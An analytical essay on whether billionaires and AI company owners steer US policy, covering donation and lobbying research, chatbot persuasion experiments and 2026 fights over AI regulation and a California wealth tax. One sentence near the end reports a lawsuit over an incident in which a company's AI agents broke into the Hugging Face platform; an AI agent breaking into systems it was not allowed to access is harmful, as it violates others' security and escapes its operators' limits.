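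Most of these respondents probably did not think of themselves as very wealthy. When asked at what point wealth becomes harmful, 56 percent chose $100 million or more, and another 11 percent said no amount was extreme. When Survation asked about a higher tax on respondents' own investments, support fell to 57 percent and opposition rose from 17 to 24 percent. That support is still surprisingly high, but both questions mentioned better public services as a benefit, and the online panel was unweighted. The poll is decent evidence that millionaires are divided, but it provides very little evidence about billionaires.

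Billionaires' political donations favor Republicans but are not unanimous. Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, reported that billionaires gave Republicans five dollars for every dollar they gave Democrats in the 2024 election. For the 2026 midterms, Americans for Tax Fairness' *No Kings–No Billionaire Kingmakers, Either* found that the 50 highest-spending billionaire families had given over $433 million by March 1, with 80 percent going to Republican candidates or conservative groups. These ratios count dollars rather than donors, so a few very large donors can make billionaires look more united than they are.

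AI companies can also oppose one another. According to a headline in Fortune's *Political donations*, Anthropic and OpenAI fought a "$27 million proxy war" over a congressional seat in Manhattan in 2026.

But rich people sometimes unite against a candidate. In the 2025 election for mayor of New York, Michael Bloomberg, a major Democratic donor, and Bill Ackman, who had endorsed Trump, both spent heavily to stop Zohran Mamdani, who promised to raise taxes on the rich. Mamdani won, which Gelman uses in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* as an example of voters having influence that money could not overcome.

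The very rich therefore don't act as a single group on every political question. A few cases can't establish when they unite, but they probably divide over parties and over rules that favour one company over another, and agree more often when a proposal threatens large fortunes in general. If so, competition among AI companies would protect the public on some questions but offer little protection on the taxation of capital.

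A commenter on Gelman's post suggested that the top 1 percent might rule even though its members disagree with one another. On this theory, a proposal reaches the political agenda only if some faction of the very rich supports it, though ordinary voters could help decide which faction wins. Pollsters mostly ask about proposals that politicians are already discussing, so studies like Gilens's would miss much of this power, and the theory is hard to test. Mamdani's campaign, however, shows that a candidate can put a proposal on the agenda against determined opposition from rich people.

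### What no existing dataset can show

Gelman and Enns both believe that political influence increases a lot between the 90th percentile and the very top. They are probably right, but nobody has estimated how responsive policy is to the very rich. Doing so would require data on very rich people's opinions of hundreds of proposals over many years, and a record of which proposals passed. The Chicago survey covered 66 questions in one metropolitan area at one time, and the founders' survey did not track policy outcomes.

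Billionaires are especially hard to survey. Page explained in an interview, *A Welcome New Twist on America’s Tax Future*, that researchers can't knock on Bill Gates's door and expect half an hour of conversation. His team instead used the web to collect the public statements and recorded actions of the 100 richest Americans. But billionaires choose what to say in public, and one who wants to abolish the tax on inheritances has good reason to keep quiet about it.

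If researchers could obtain the data, the statistical analysis would be easier for the very rich than for the affluent. With a correlation of 0.67 between two groups' preferences, instead of 0.94, the standard errors of their slopes would be only about a third larger than if the preferences were uncorrelated. Deciding whose opinion to measure would be harder. A survey gives every billionaire equal weight, but one who spends heavily on politics may have more influence than dozens who are politically inactive.

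## How money becomes influence over policy

Nobody has measured how closely policy follows the preferences of the very rich, but researchers have studied several ways money could influence it. Rich people and companies can pay for election campaigns, get meetings with politicians and hire lobbyists. They can also keep proposals from coming up for debate, own newspapers and social media platforms, or make governments fear that they will invest elsewhere. Researchers know much more about donations, meetings and lobbying than about the rest, mainly because those three leave records.

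### Election spending

Someone who dislikes a government's policies can try to change who governs. American law lets an individual give a candidate at most $3,500 per election, but super PACs, which campaign independently of candidates, can take donations of any size. Twenty people put over $2 billion into the 2026 federal races, according to a New York Times count cited in *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026). According to the transparency group OpenSecrets, 1 percent of donors supplied 98 percent of the donations to outside groups.

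Much of what campaigns buy seems to persuade very few people. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Their best estimate was that campaign contact had zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. But they found that campaigns could persuade voters when the opponent held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable people. Campaigns could also persuade voters long before election day, but that effect faded.

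Television advertising is somewhat more effective. Neighbouring counties often belong to different television markets, so similar voters see different numbers of political ads. Comparisons of such counties from 2000 to 2018 imply that an extra vote costs about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a race for governor. Ads work better in less prominent races because voters know less about the candidates. At $200 a vote, a Senate candidate who outspends an opponent by $2 million could gain about 10,000 votes, enough to decide a close race.

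Returns to advertising fall little until the number of ads becomes very high. But the effect depends on a campaign's advantage over its opponent, who can usually raise more money too. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections*, Cox (2024) modelled how this competition worked after a 2010 Supreme Court decision made super PACs possible. Cox found that competition reduced super PACs' effects on congressional elections, although they helped Republicans on average.

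Challengers may gain more from campaign spending than incumbents do. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, summarises five experiments with campaign mailings in which spending helped challengers but had a negligible effect for incumbents. A strict limit on campaign spending could therefore protect politicians already in office. Public funding avoids this problem if it gives challengers enough money to become known.

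Campaign money might win more votes in primaries than in general elections, because primary voters can't just choose their usual party, but the evidence is mixed. HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes* reports that Kalla and Broockman considered voters more persuadable in primaries and in votes on ballot measures. Bird and Peress (2025), in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, found that ads in presidential primaries gained about as many votes as earlier research had found in general elections. They used surveys of over 800,000 people and studied ads that spilled over into states whose own primaries were not imminent, so that candidates' choice of where to advertise would not distort the result.

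Money may have more effect in House primaries because there is less opposing money. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) reports that the parties' main super PACs rarely spend large sums there. Pro-Israel groups spent nearly $8 million against Representative Thomas Massie, who lost his primary, and by May cryptocurrency and AI groups had mostly succeeded in promoting their preferred candidates.

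But heavy spending often failed in 2026, even in primaries. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent over $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Democratic primary for an Illinois Senate seat, and she won. Brown (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that the AI and cryptocurrency industries lost most of the Illinois contests they entered. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in the general election also lost.

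Elon Musk, the largest donor, did no better. Mesa (2026), in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, reports that he gave more than $445 million to Republican causes. Over $200 million of it went to Texas, where Democrats won the races for senator and governor. Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, adds that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

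These results suggest that spending wins fewer votes per dollar at this scale. If Musk's $200 million had won one vote for every $200, the Texas Republicans would have received about a million fewer votes without it, which is hard to believe. The results don't prove that the money was useless, because a candidate who loses after heavy spending might have lost by more without it.

### Access to politicians

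Donors may also get more of a politician's attention. Meeting records can't show whether donations are the reason, because people give to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians like meeting allies. Kalla and Broockman (2016) therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 House members, all from one party, asking them to meet about a dozen local people who had given money to political campaigns. The emails were identical except that a randomly chosen third called these people donors and the rest called them constituents.

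| Most senior person the group met | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Calling people donors made little difference to whether they got a meeting but a large difference to whom they met. Of the 64 offices told that the people were donors, eight offered a meeting with the member or a chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127. These numbers are small, but chance would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.006). The evidence is weaker for meetings with members themselves, which five offices in the donor group and three in the other group offered (p = 0.07).

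This experiment is the best causal evidence that donations bring something ordinary citizens don't get. It doesn't show that donors got the policy they wanted. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the share was the same in both groups, and Congress never voted on it. A separate experiment with public records requests to American cities found no evidence that donors got better treatment, but a records request takes up none of a politician's time.

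The experiment also didn't vary the size of the donation, so it can't show whether someone who gives $10 million gets much more access than someone who gives $1,000. Access must have some limit, because a politician has only so many hours, and time spent with donors leaves less for everyone else.

Vouchers could reduce the advantage of being a donor. Since 2017, Seattle has mailed residents vouchers that they can give to candidates for city office. If most constituents were donors, a politician's staff would learn little from hearing that a visitor was one. But politicians would still know who had given millions of dollars to them or their opponents.

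### Lobbying

Organised groups spend much more on lobbying than on donations. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a book by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, put federal lobbying spending at about $2 billion a year in the 2000s, compared with about $500 million in campaign contributions per two-year election cycle. Lobbyists spend much of their time helping legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, finding outside supporters and working out which votes can still be won.

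Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington over four years and compared the resources on each side. The side with more resources won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the kind of resource, which is close to chance. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

One of their cases was a 3 percent tax on telephone bills, created in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Phone companies and consumer groups wanted to abolish it, and no organised group opposed them. The House voted to abolish it, with only two members against. The bill stalled in the Senate, a last attempt to attach it to a spending bill failed, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that would have covered the lost revenue was gone.

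Several things could explain why the richer side doesn't win more often. Rich and poor groups often work together, as they did on the telephone tax, so a poor group shares in the victories of its wealthy allies. A strong campaign also provokes the other side to spend more. Existing laws already reflect earlier lobbying, too. An industry that won a favourable law 20 years ago can spend heavily just to keep it, and a study of changes in policy would miss much of what that industry's money had bought.

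Lobbying could also be profitable even if its effect is too small to measure. It pays when

Δp × V > c

where Δp is the change in the probability of success, V is the value of the policy to the company and c is the cost of lobbying. If a policy is worth $1 billion and lobbying costs $1 million, the company breaks even when lobbying raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. To detect an effect that small reliably, researchers would need to compare millions of proposals. Baumgartner and colleagues had 98 issues, so their data can rule out the idea that the richer side nearly always wins but not the idea that lobbying is a good investment.

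The result from Baumgartner and colleagues seems to conflict with Gilens and Page's finding that interest groups influence policy. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that the positions of a small top tier of groups may affect policy even though the total money on each side cancels out. Both findings could then be true, since Gilens and Page counted powerful groups while Baumgartner and colleagues added up resources.

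Limits on campaign donations don't restrict lobbying. Bell and Korinek (*AI's economic peril to democracy*, 2024) propose public campaign funding and closing the "revolving doors" through which officials become lobbyists. In Baumgartner and colleagues' study, businesses had more than three times as many recent former officials working for them as citizens' groups did. Groups with more former officials succeeded slightly more often on two of four measures, but the relationship was so weak that a ban would probably change few outcomes.

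### Keeping proposals off the agenda

All of this evidence concerns proposals that reached public debate. A donor or lobbyist might do better by keeping a proposal from getting that far, which also avoids a public fight.

Opinion data can't reveal influence that keeps proposals off the agenda. Suppose most people favour 20 proposals and the owners of AI companies oppose eight of them. The owners persuade committee chairs never to take up those eight, so no pollster asks about them. Congress considers the other 12, which the owners also support, and passes six. In the data, the owners support every proposal, including the six that fail, so they appear to have no influence even though they blocked all eight proposals they opposed.

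The same reasoning makes the theory hard to prove. *Lobbying and Policy Change* found that the problems of the poor are absent from the congressional agenda, according to a review published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Richer groups may keep these problems off the agenda, or poor people may have few organisations to raise them, in which case nobody needs to block anything. Baumgartner and colleagues also interviewed a lobbyist whose ally in Congress voted as asked but would not press colleagues to do the same. The lobbyist believed the ally was hoping for donations from technology companies. That is only one lobbyist's interpretation, but someone looking only at votes would have counted the ally as loyal.

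Public funding and vouchers might do more good by influencing which subjects candidates raise than in elections themselves. A candidate who can pay for a campaign without rich donors is freer to raise subjects those donors dislike. Persson and Sundell's null result on campaign finance rules doesn't count against this, because it concerned only disclosure rules.

In some American states, citizens can also put a proposal directly on the ballot. California voted on a wealth tax in November 2026, and Gioino reported that it was trailing the day after the election, even as billionaire-backed candidates lost elsewhere. We can't tell from one result what spending contributed. But if Kalla and Broockman are right that voters are easier to persuade on ballot measures, rich people who fail to keep a tax off the agenda still have a good chance of defeating it.

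### Owning media and platforms

The owner of a newspaper or social media platform can influence what people read without paying for advertising. A platform's owner can also change the rules that determine which posts people see. Donation limits do not apply to an owner's posts, and using the platform for politics costs almost nothing extra once someone has bought it.

Musk owns X and also made political donations. *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence* (Cameron, 2026) describes steady pro-Republican posts alongside the spending, including one claiming that the "fate of Texas and America is at stake". Musk's side won in 2024 and lost in 2026. Neither result shows how much the platform mattered, because the posts, the money and the national mood all affected voters at the same time. To measure the effect of ownership, researchers would need to compare similar people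 who differ only in what the owner's platform shows them.

Owners' influence also depends on what else people read. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* warns that economic trends in media and technology threaten already weak sources of trustworthy information. If independent newspapers close, the owners of the remaining outlets gain influence without spending more, and a rich person can buy a larger share of the news for the same money.

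### The threat to invest elsewhere

Companies can influence governments without donating or lobbying. A government that needs jobs and tax revenue may drop a proposal because it fears investors will leave. Political scientists call this structural power. Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, cautions against assuming that business gets its way mainly through the money it spends on advocacy and campaigns.

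The threat works through simple arithmetic. If a government raises its tax on profits from rate t to a higher rate t′, it collects more money only if the share of profits that leaves the country is smaller than

1 − t/t′

If a government raises its tax on profits from 20 to 30 percent and more than a third of the taxable profits leave the country, it ends up with less revenue than before. Companies know better than the government how much they would really move, so they have reason to exaggerate, and they don't have to move anything if the bluff works.

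Companies' threats to move if taxes rise are very hard to study. If a threat succeeds, no company moves and no tax rises, so the record looks the same as if nobody had wanted the tax. Elkjær and Iversen found that the rich did not pay a smaller share of their income as they grew richer, which suggests that such threats have limits.

AI could strengthen or weaken the influence companies gain by threatening to invest elsewhere. A company that needs few employees can choose among more countries, which makes its threat more believable before it builds anything. But once it has built a data centre, it can't move it and may have to accept a higher tax. Agreements between countries on minimum taxes could reduce this influence if enough countries joined, but campaign finance reform doesn't affect it.

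### Why is there so little money in politics?

If money can buy policy in these ways, it is strange that people don't spend more on politics. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1972 that American campaigns cost about $200 million, while government decisions were worth hundreds of billions. In *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) found the same puzzle in 2000, when campaign spending was $3 billion, or 0.15 percent of the $2 trillion federal budget.

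The ratio of election spending to the federal budget has hardly changed. *What Nearly $12 Billion Couldn't Buy* (Hamrick, 2026) cites an OpenSecrets projection of $11.9 billion in spending on the 2026 federal elections, about 0.17 percent of a federal budget of roughly $7 trillion.

One estimate for the sugar industry implied that $192,000 in donations in 1985 saved a subsidy worth over $5 billion over the next five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar donated. If such returns were common, companies would be rushing to donate, but 40 percent of the Fortune 500 did not have a political action committee (PAC), the kind of fund through which companies make donations. Legal limits were not what kept donations low, since only 4 percent of PAC donations to congressional candidates were at or near the $10,000 maximum.

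Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that donations buy very little influence. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of how donations relate to votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations had no significant effect or the opposite of the expected one. They also analysed House members' scores, out of 100, for how often they voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs changed a member's score by at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed it by more than 30. When they compared each member's scores only with that member's own scores at other times, the effect of donations disappeared.

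The 2003 paper "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" argues that people mostly give to politics as they give to charity, because they care about a cause or a friend asked them to. The average individual donation was about $115. Even top executives gave only about 0.05 percent of their pay, close to the 0.04 percent of national income that went to campaigns.

This is strong evidence against the idea that companies routinely buy votes in Congress with small donations, but weaker evidence about other kinds of influence. A legislator can help a donor long before a vote by rewriting a clause or letting a bill die in committee. Studies of votes can also overstate the effect of donations if donors give mainly to legislators who already agree with them, or understate it if donors give mainly to those whose support is in doubt.

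Money can also influence people without anyone spending it. Kalla and Broockman say that researchers who count only actual donations are like police who decide that guns hardly matter in robberies because robbers rarely fire them. If a legislator drops a bill because a super PAC might spend $10 million on an opponent, the super PAC gets what it wanted without spending anything. But the threat has to be believable. The American Prospect (2026) notes that Fairshake lost no primaries in 2024 and then lost two in one day in Illinois. Those defeats may have hurt its reputation more than its finances.

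Another reply is that influence may be cheap because politicians compete to sell it. *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?* (Ansolabehere 2013) describes an extreme case in which many politicians want one company's support, so the company can get a lot for a small donation. Ansolabehere and colleagues thought this unrealistic because other donors would see the bargain and join in. That objection is good for most policies, but it is less convincing for technical rules that few people follow, or when nobody else can match the largest donor's fortune.

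Even if political giving is a form of consumption, it could become a problem as fortunes grow. The 21 million Americans who gave in 2000 mostly gave small amounts. In 2026, by OpenSecrets' count, 100 people accounted for 64 percent of outside groups' spending. Cameron calls Musk a near-trillionaire, and $445 million is less than 0.05 percent of a trillion dollars, so Musk could spend a record amount on politics while using a trivial part of his fortune. If rich people spend on politics because they enjoy it, their spending will grow with their wealth whether or not they expect a return. Politicians who need the money will still have a reason to please them.

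### How AI changes the price of persuasion

AI could make persuasion cheaper by holding a separate conversation with each voter. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on chatbot persuasion with more than 10,000 people. In the first, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. In the second experiment, on three different issues, chatbots were no more persuasive than ordinary campaign ads.

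Outside an experiment, anyone who wants to persuade voters with a chatbot must first get them to talk to it. Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and also paid people to talk to it. They estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for a video ad.

That comparison makes chatbots look better than they probably were. The cost of persuading one voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance of persuading that person. For video ads, Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1 percent of the effect in the experiment would survive in real life:

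$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

The 1 percent figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14 percent, which lowers the cost of a video ad to about $7 per persuaded voter. For chatbots, they assumed that the whole effect would survive. If the median estimate is used for video and that assumption is kept for chatbots, chatbots would cost roughly seven to ten times as much as video per persuaded voter.

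The chatbots were also hard to use on a large scale. Chen and colleagues estimated that advertising a chatbot on Meta to half of all American adults would gain about 57,000 votes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, also treats the cost of getting voters to engage as the main limit. It describes experiments in three countries in which short conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences, and part of the effect lasted more than a month.

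These figures will not stay accurate for long, because Chen and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer models have far surpassed. More importantly, a company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay people to use it. If the company instructed the chatbot to favour certain policies, it could try to persuade users in conversation at almost no extra cost, while a rival campaign would have to buy advertisements to reach the same people. Limits on campaign donations might not apply to this kind of persuasion.

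Detailed personal data may give owners less of an advantage than many people expect. According to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), none of the three experiments that tested tailored messages found them significantly more persuasive than general ones. A small campaign with one good message could then persuade voters about as well as a company with personal data on everyone, provided the campaign could reach those voters.

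### Would citizens' groups gain as much as owners?

There is much less evidence on automated lobbying than on automated persuasion, so what follows is mostly inference from how lobbying works. AI can read bills, find the clauses that affect a group, draft amendments and write comments on proposed regulations. Businesses can already pay for this work, but many citizens' groups cannot. In Baumgartner and colleagues' data, the average business spent about $1,048,000 on lobbying and the average citizens' group about $178,000.

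Suppose a proper response to a proposed regulation costs $50,000 in expert time, and 30 relevant regulations come up each year. A business can afford to respond to 20 of them and a citizens' group to three. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, both can respond to all 30. The citizens' group gains far more, because it was previously missing from 27 of the 30 decisions. This could matter a good deal in practice, since 16 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied had only one side.

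The business would keep its advantage, because it would still have almost six times as much to spend on each response. It could run more analyses, hire people to check them and pay for better models. Owners of AI companies could also use models they had not released to anyone else. Cheap AI would help citizens' groups catch up where the first competent response matters most, but it might not help them at all where the best response wins.

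AI could make access to politicians more unequal. If it lets every group send thousands of well-written letters, a legislator's staff will learn less from them and may stop paying attention. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* similarly warns that efforts to replace political communication with AI may erode representative democracy. With letters less informative, politicians would have more reason to rely on people they know or can easily verify, who are likely to include donors. AI can't add hours to a politician's day or time to the legislative calendar, so competition for meetings and places on the agenda could increase as proposals become easier to write.

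AI may also increase what companies are willing to spend on lobbying. If it raises the value of a rule to an industry from $1 billion to $100 billion, $1 million of lobbying needs to raise the chance of success by only 1 in 100,000 to pay for itself, rather than 1 in 1,000. Owners could then rationally spend on methods that are very unlikely to change the outcome. The public might have just as much at stake, but a citizen whose share is a few hundred dollars has little reason to contribute, and cheaper lobbying tools won't help a group that can't raise money or find members.

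## AI regulation in the United States as a test

Rich and middle-income Americans agree on most policies, so researchers can rarely tell whose wishes legislators follow. AI regulation is a clearer test because, since 2025, much of the AI industry has fought the kind of rules that most Americans seem to favour. Congress, the president, state governments and voters have all had to make decisions about these rules.

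### What the public and the industry want

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said "too fast". Thirty-nine percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, so many voters who want tighter rules have no obvious party to vote for.

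Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still dislike a particular law, but people also favour oversight when asked about it more directly. In the same poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026) describes a June poll in which 68 percent supported a formal review process for advanced models. Opinion about AI in general is less settled. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that a majority seems optimistic about AI's overall impact, and that answers depend on how pollsters frame the question.

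The AI industry is divided over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wants to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). A rival network, Public First, says it wants tighter regulation. The disagreement is therefore mainly between the public and one part of the industry, though that part includes some of the industry's richest investors.

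Nobody can estimate responsiveness from this case alone. In the simplest equation, the slope is

β = covariance of support and adoption / variance of support

where the variance measures how much public support differs from one proposal to the next. If about 70 percent of people favour stricter oversight every time, the variance is zero and the slope is undefined. A government that always followed the public and one that ignored it could then leave the same record. But one can still check whether outcomes matched majority opinion, and the details of each decision give some clues about influence.

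### Who spent what in 2026

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Public First followed some months later. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go to elections.

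Using federal campaign finance records, Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores had written an AI safety bill in the New York legislature and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost in June. His defeat may discourage other legislators from writing such bills, but one primary can't show whether the money caused the defeat, especially since some of it supported him.

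The networks then spent much less. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, notes that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and reported having $34 million left. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. If so, public opinion limited what the industry could do with its money. But a super PAC with $34 million can still frighten a legislator who faces a primary in 2028.

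Cryptocurrency and AI companies spent $250 million on the midterms, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). White attributes $170 million to crypto, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI. The official filings may be incomplete. Bot Mutiny notes that over $30 million of Leading the Future's money passed through companies newly set up in Delaware, and a watchdog group says this broke federal disclosure rules.

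*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted 12 competitive races with a declared winner the day after the election. Crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of them. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, and much of that was crypto money. The AI groups' biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, also lost. Stan reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Public First is a rival of Leading the Future and had an interest in describing them that way. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of the outcomes to voters' anger about data centres.

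Super PACs can make their record look better by supporting candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Legislators who look only at the 92 percent will overestimate the risk of opposing the industry, which gives the industry more influence.

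### The attempt to block state laws

The industry's main aim in Washington has been preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. In the summer of 2025, Republican leaders put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill, which failed in December. They had help from the White House and what Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) calls a powerful coalition of tech companies.

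Both outcomes fit what most of the public seems to want. They are also good evidence that owners can lose, even with the president on their side. But the industry needed Congress to pass something, and most proposals fail whoever supports them. The 99–1 vote probably also exaggerates the opposition. Senator Ted Cruz had supported the moratorium, and Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025) reports that he still treated it as a priority months later.

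It is harder to say that the public caused the defeats. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) lists state lawmakers, attorneys general and prominent supporters of the president among the opponents. State officials had their own reason to object, since preemption would have reduced their power. The public may therefore have got what it wanted because state officials, a more influential group, wanted it too. That would be coincidental representation, though the more influential group isn't rich.

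After the second defeat, the president issued an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so this one told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a national framework by the end of the year, including preemption of state laws.

The proposals have since become less favourable to the industry. The version that failed in December 2025 would have overridden most state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. By June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House had drafted a bill that combined a three-year block on state laws with a federal framework, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In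 September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but warned that regulation might take a while. Companies have failed to get rid of the state laws, but while Congress delays, they avoid the federal rules that most people seem to want.

### What happened to the state laws

California adopted the first state law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, in September 2025. New York's similar bill, the RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, shows why legislators' votes can be a misleading measure of the industry's influence. It passed by 58 votes to 1 in the state Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*, and those margins alone would suggest that the industry had almost no influence.

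But the governor signed the bill only after negotiating amendments. These cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. They also removed a requirement for independent audits, after months of negotiations that involved what NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) calls "heavy industry influence". New York still has a safety law, which probably satisfies most people who want one, but companies seem to have decided much of what it requires.

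Illinois kept the audit requirement in its AI safety law, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law is the first in the country to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Tech companies lobbied hard there too, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

Comparing New York and Illinois suggests that companies have less influence when some of the largest ones won't join the opposition. But the two states had different governors, and Illinois acted a year later, when companies already had to comply with California's law. The comparison also doesn't show whether the public had any influence. If legislators can pass audit requirements only when leading companies don't object, those companies still have something close to a veto.

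In Colorado, a company stopped a state law by suing. The law was a broader one, covering automated decisions that affect people's access to opportunities and services. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. A federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on April 27. State lawmakers introduced a replacement on May 1, and the governor signed it two weeks later. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, it exempts many of the industries likely to use such systems, and individuals can't sue under it.

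Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes the replacement as a likely response to federal pressure on state AI laws. But McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* points out that the bill also followed recommendations from a working group the governor had convened the previous autumn. The lawsuit may have sped up a retreat that had already begun.

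New York fits a pattern in which owners lose when the public is watching and win when it isn't. The defence bill doesn't fit, because the industry lost there even though few voters followed the negotiations.

### When the government acts against a company

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales to other countries, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. A June executive order had asked companies to voluntarily give the government early access to top models, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

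One of the richest AI companies could not keep its best products on the market when officials objected, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI's owners already control the government. The intervention resembles the formal review that 68 percent of people wanted in June, but Congress never voted on it, and there is no sign that public opinion prompted it. The Information (2026) reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so people can't judge whether the framework provides the review they wanted. A company whose products depend on officials' approval also has a strong reason to seek influence over those officials.

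The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with the president on September 29, is less strict, since its commitments are voluntary. In December, Reuters (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors before those standards are final.

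The accord moves companies closer to what the public wants, but it can't show who has influence. Companies may have agreed because they feared stricter laws, in which case public opinion mattered even without a vote. Or they may have agreed only to things they were already willing to do. One way to tell would be to see what happens when a company breaks a promise that has become expensive to keep.

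California sued OpenAI on November 16 over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reports that the state blames inadequate safeguards. OpenAI may still win, but California did not need the company's consent to sue, whereas the White House needed it for the accord.

### The California billionaire tax

Owners won most clearly on taxation. California's Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. Voters rejected it by 52.8 to 47.2 percent (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). The union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for health care. Opponents, including the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, outspent supporters by more than ten to one.

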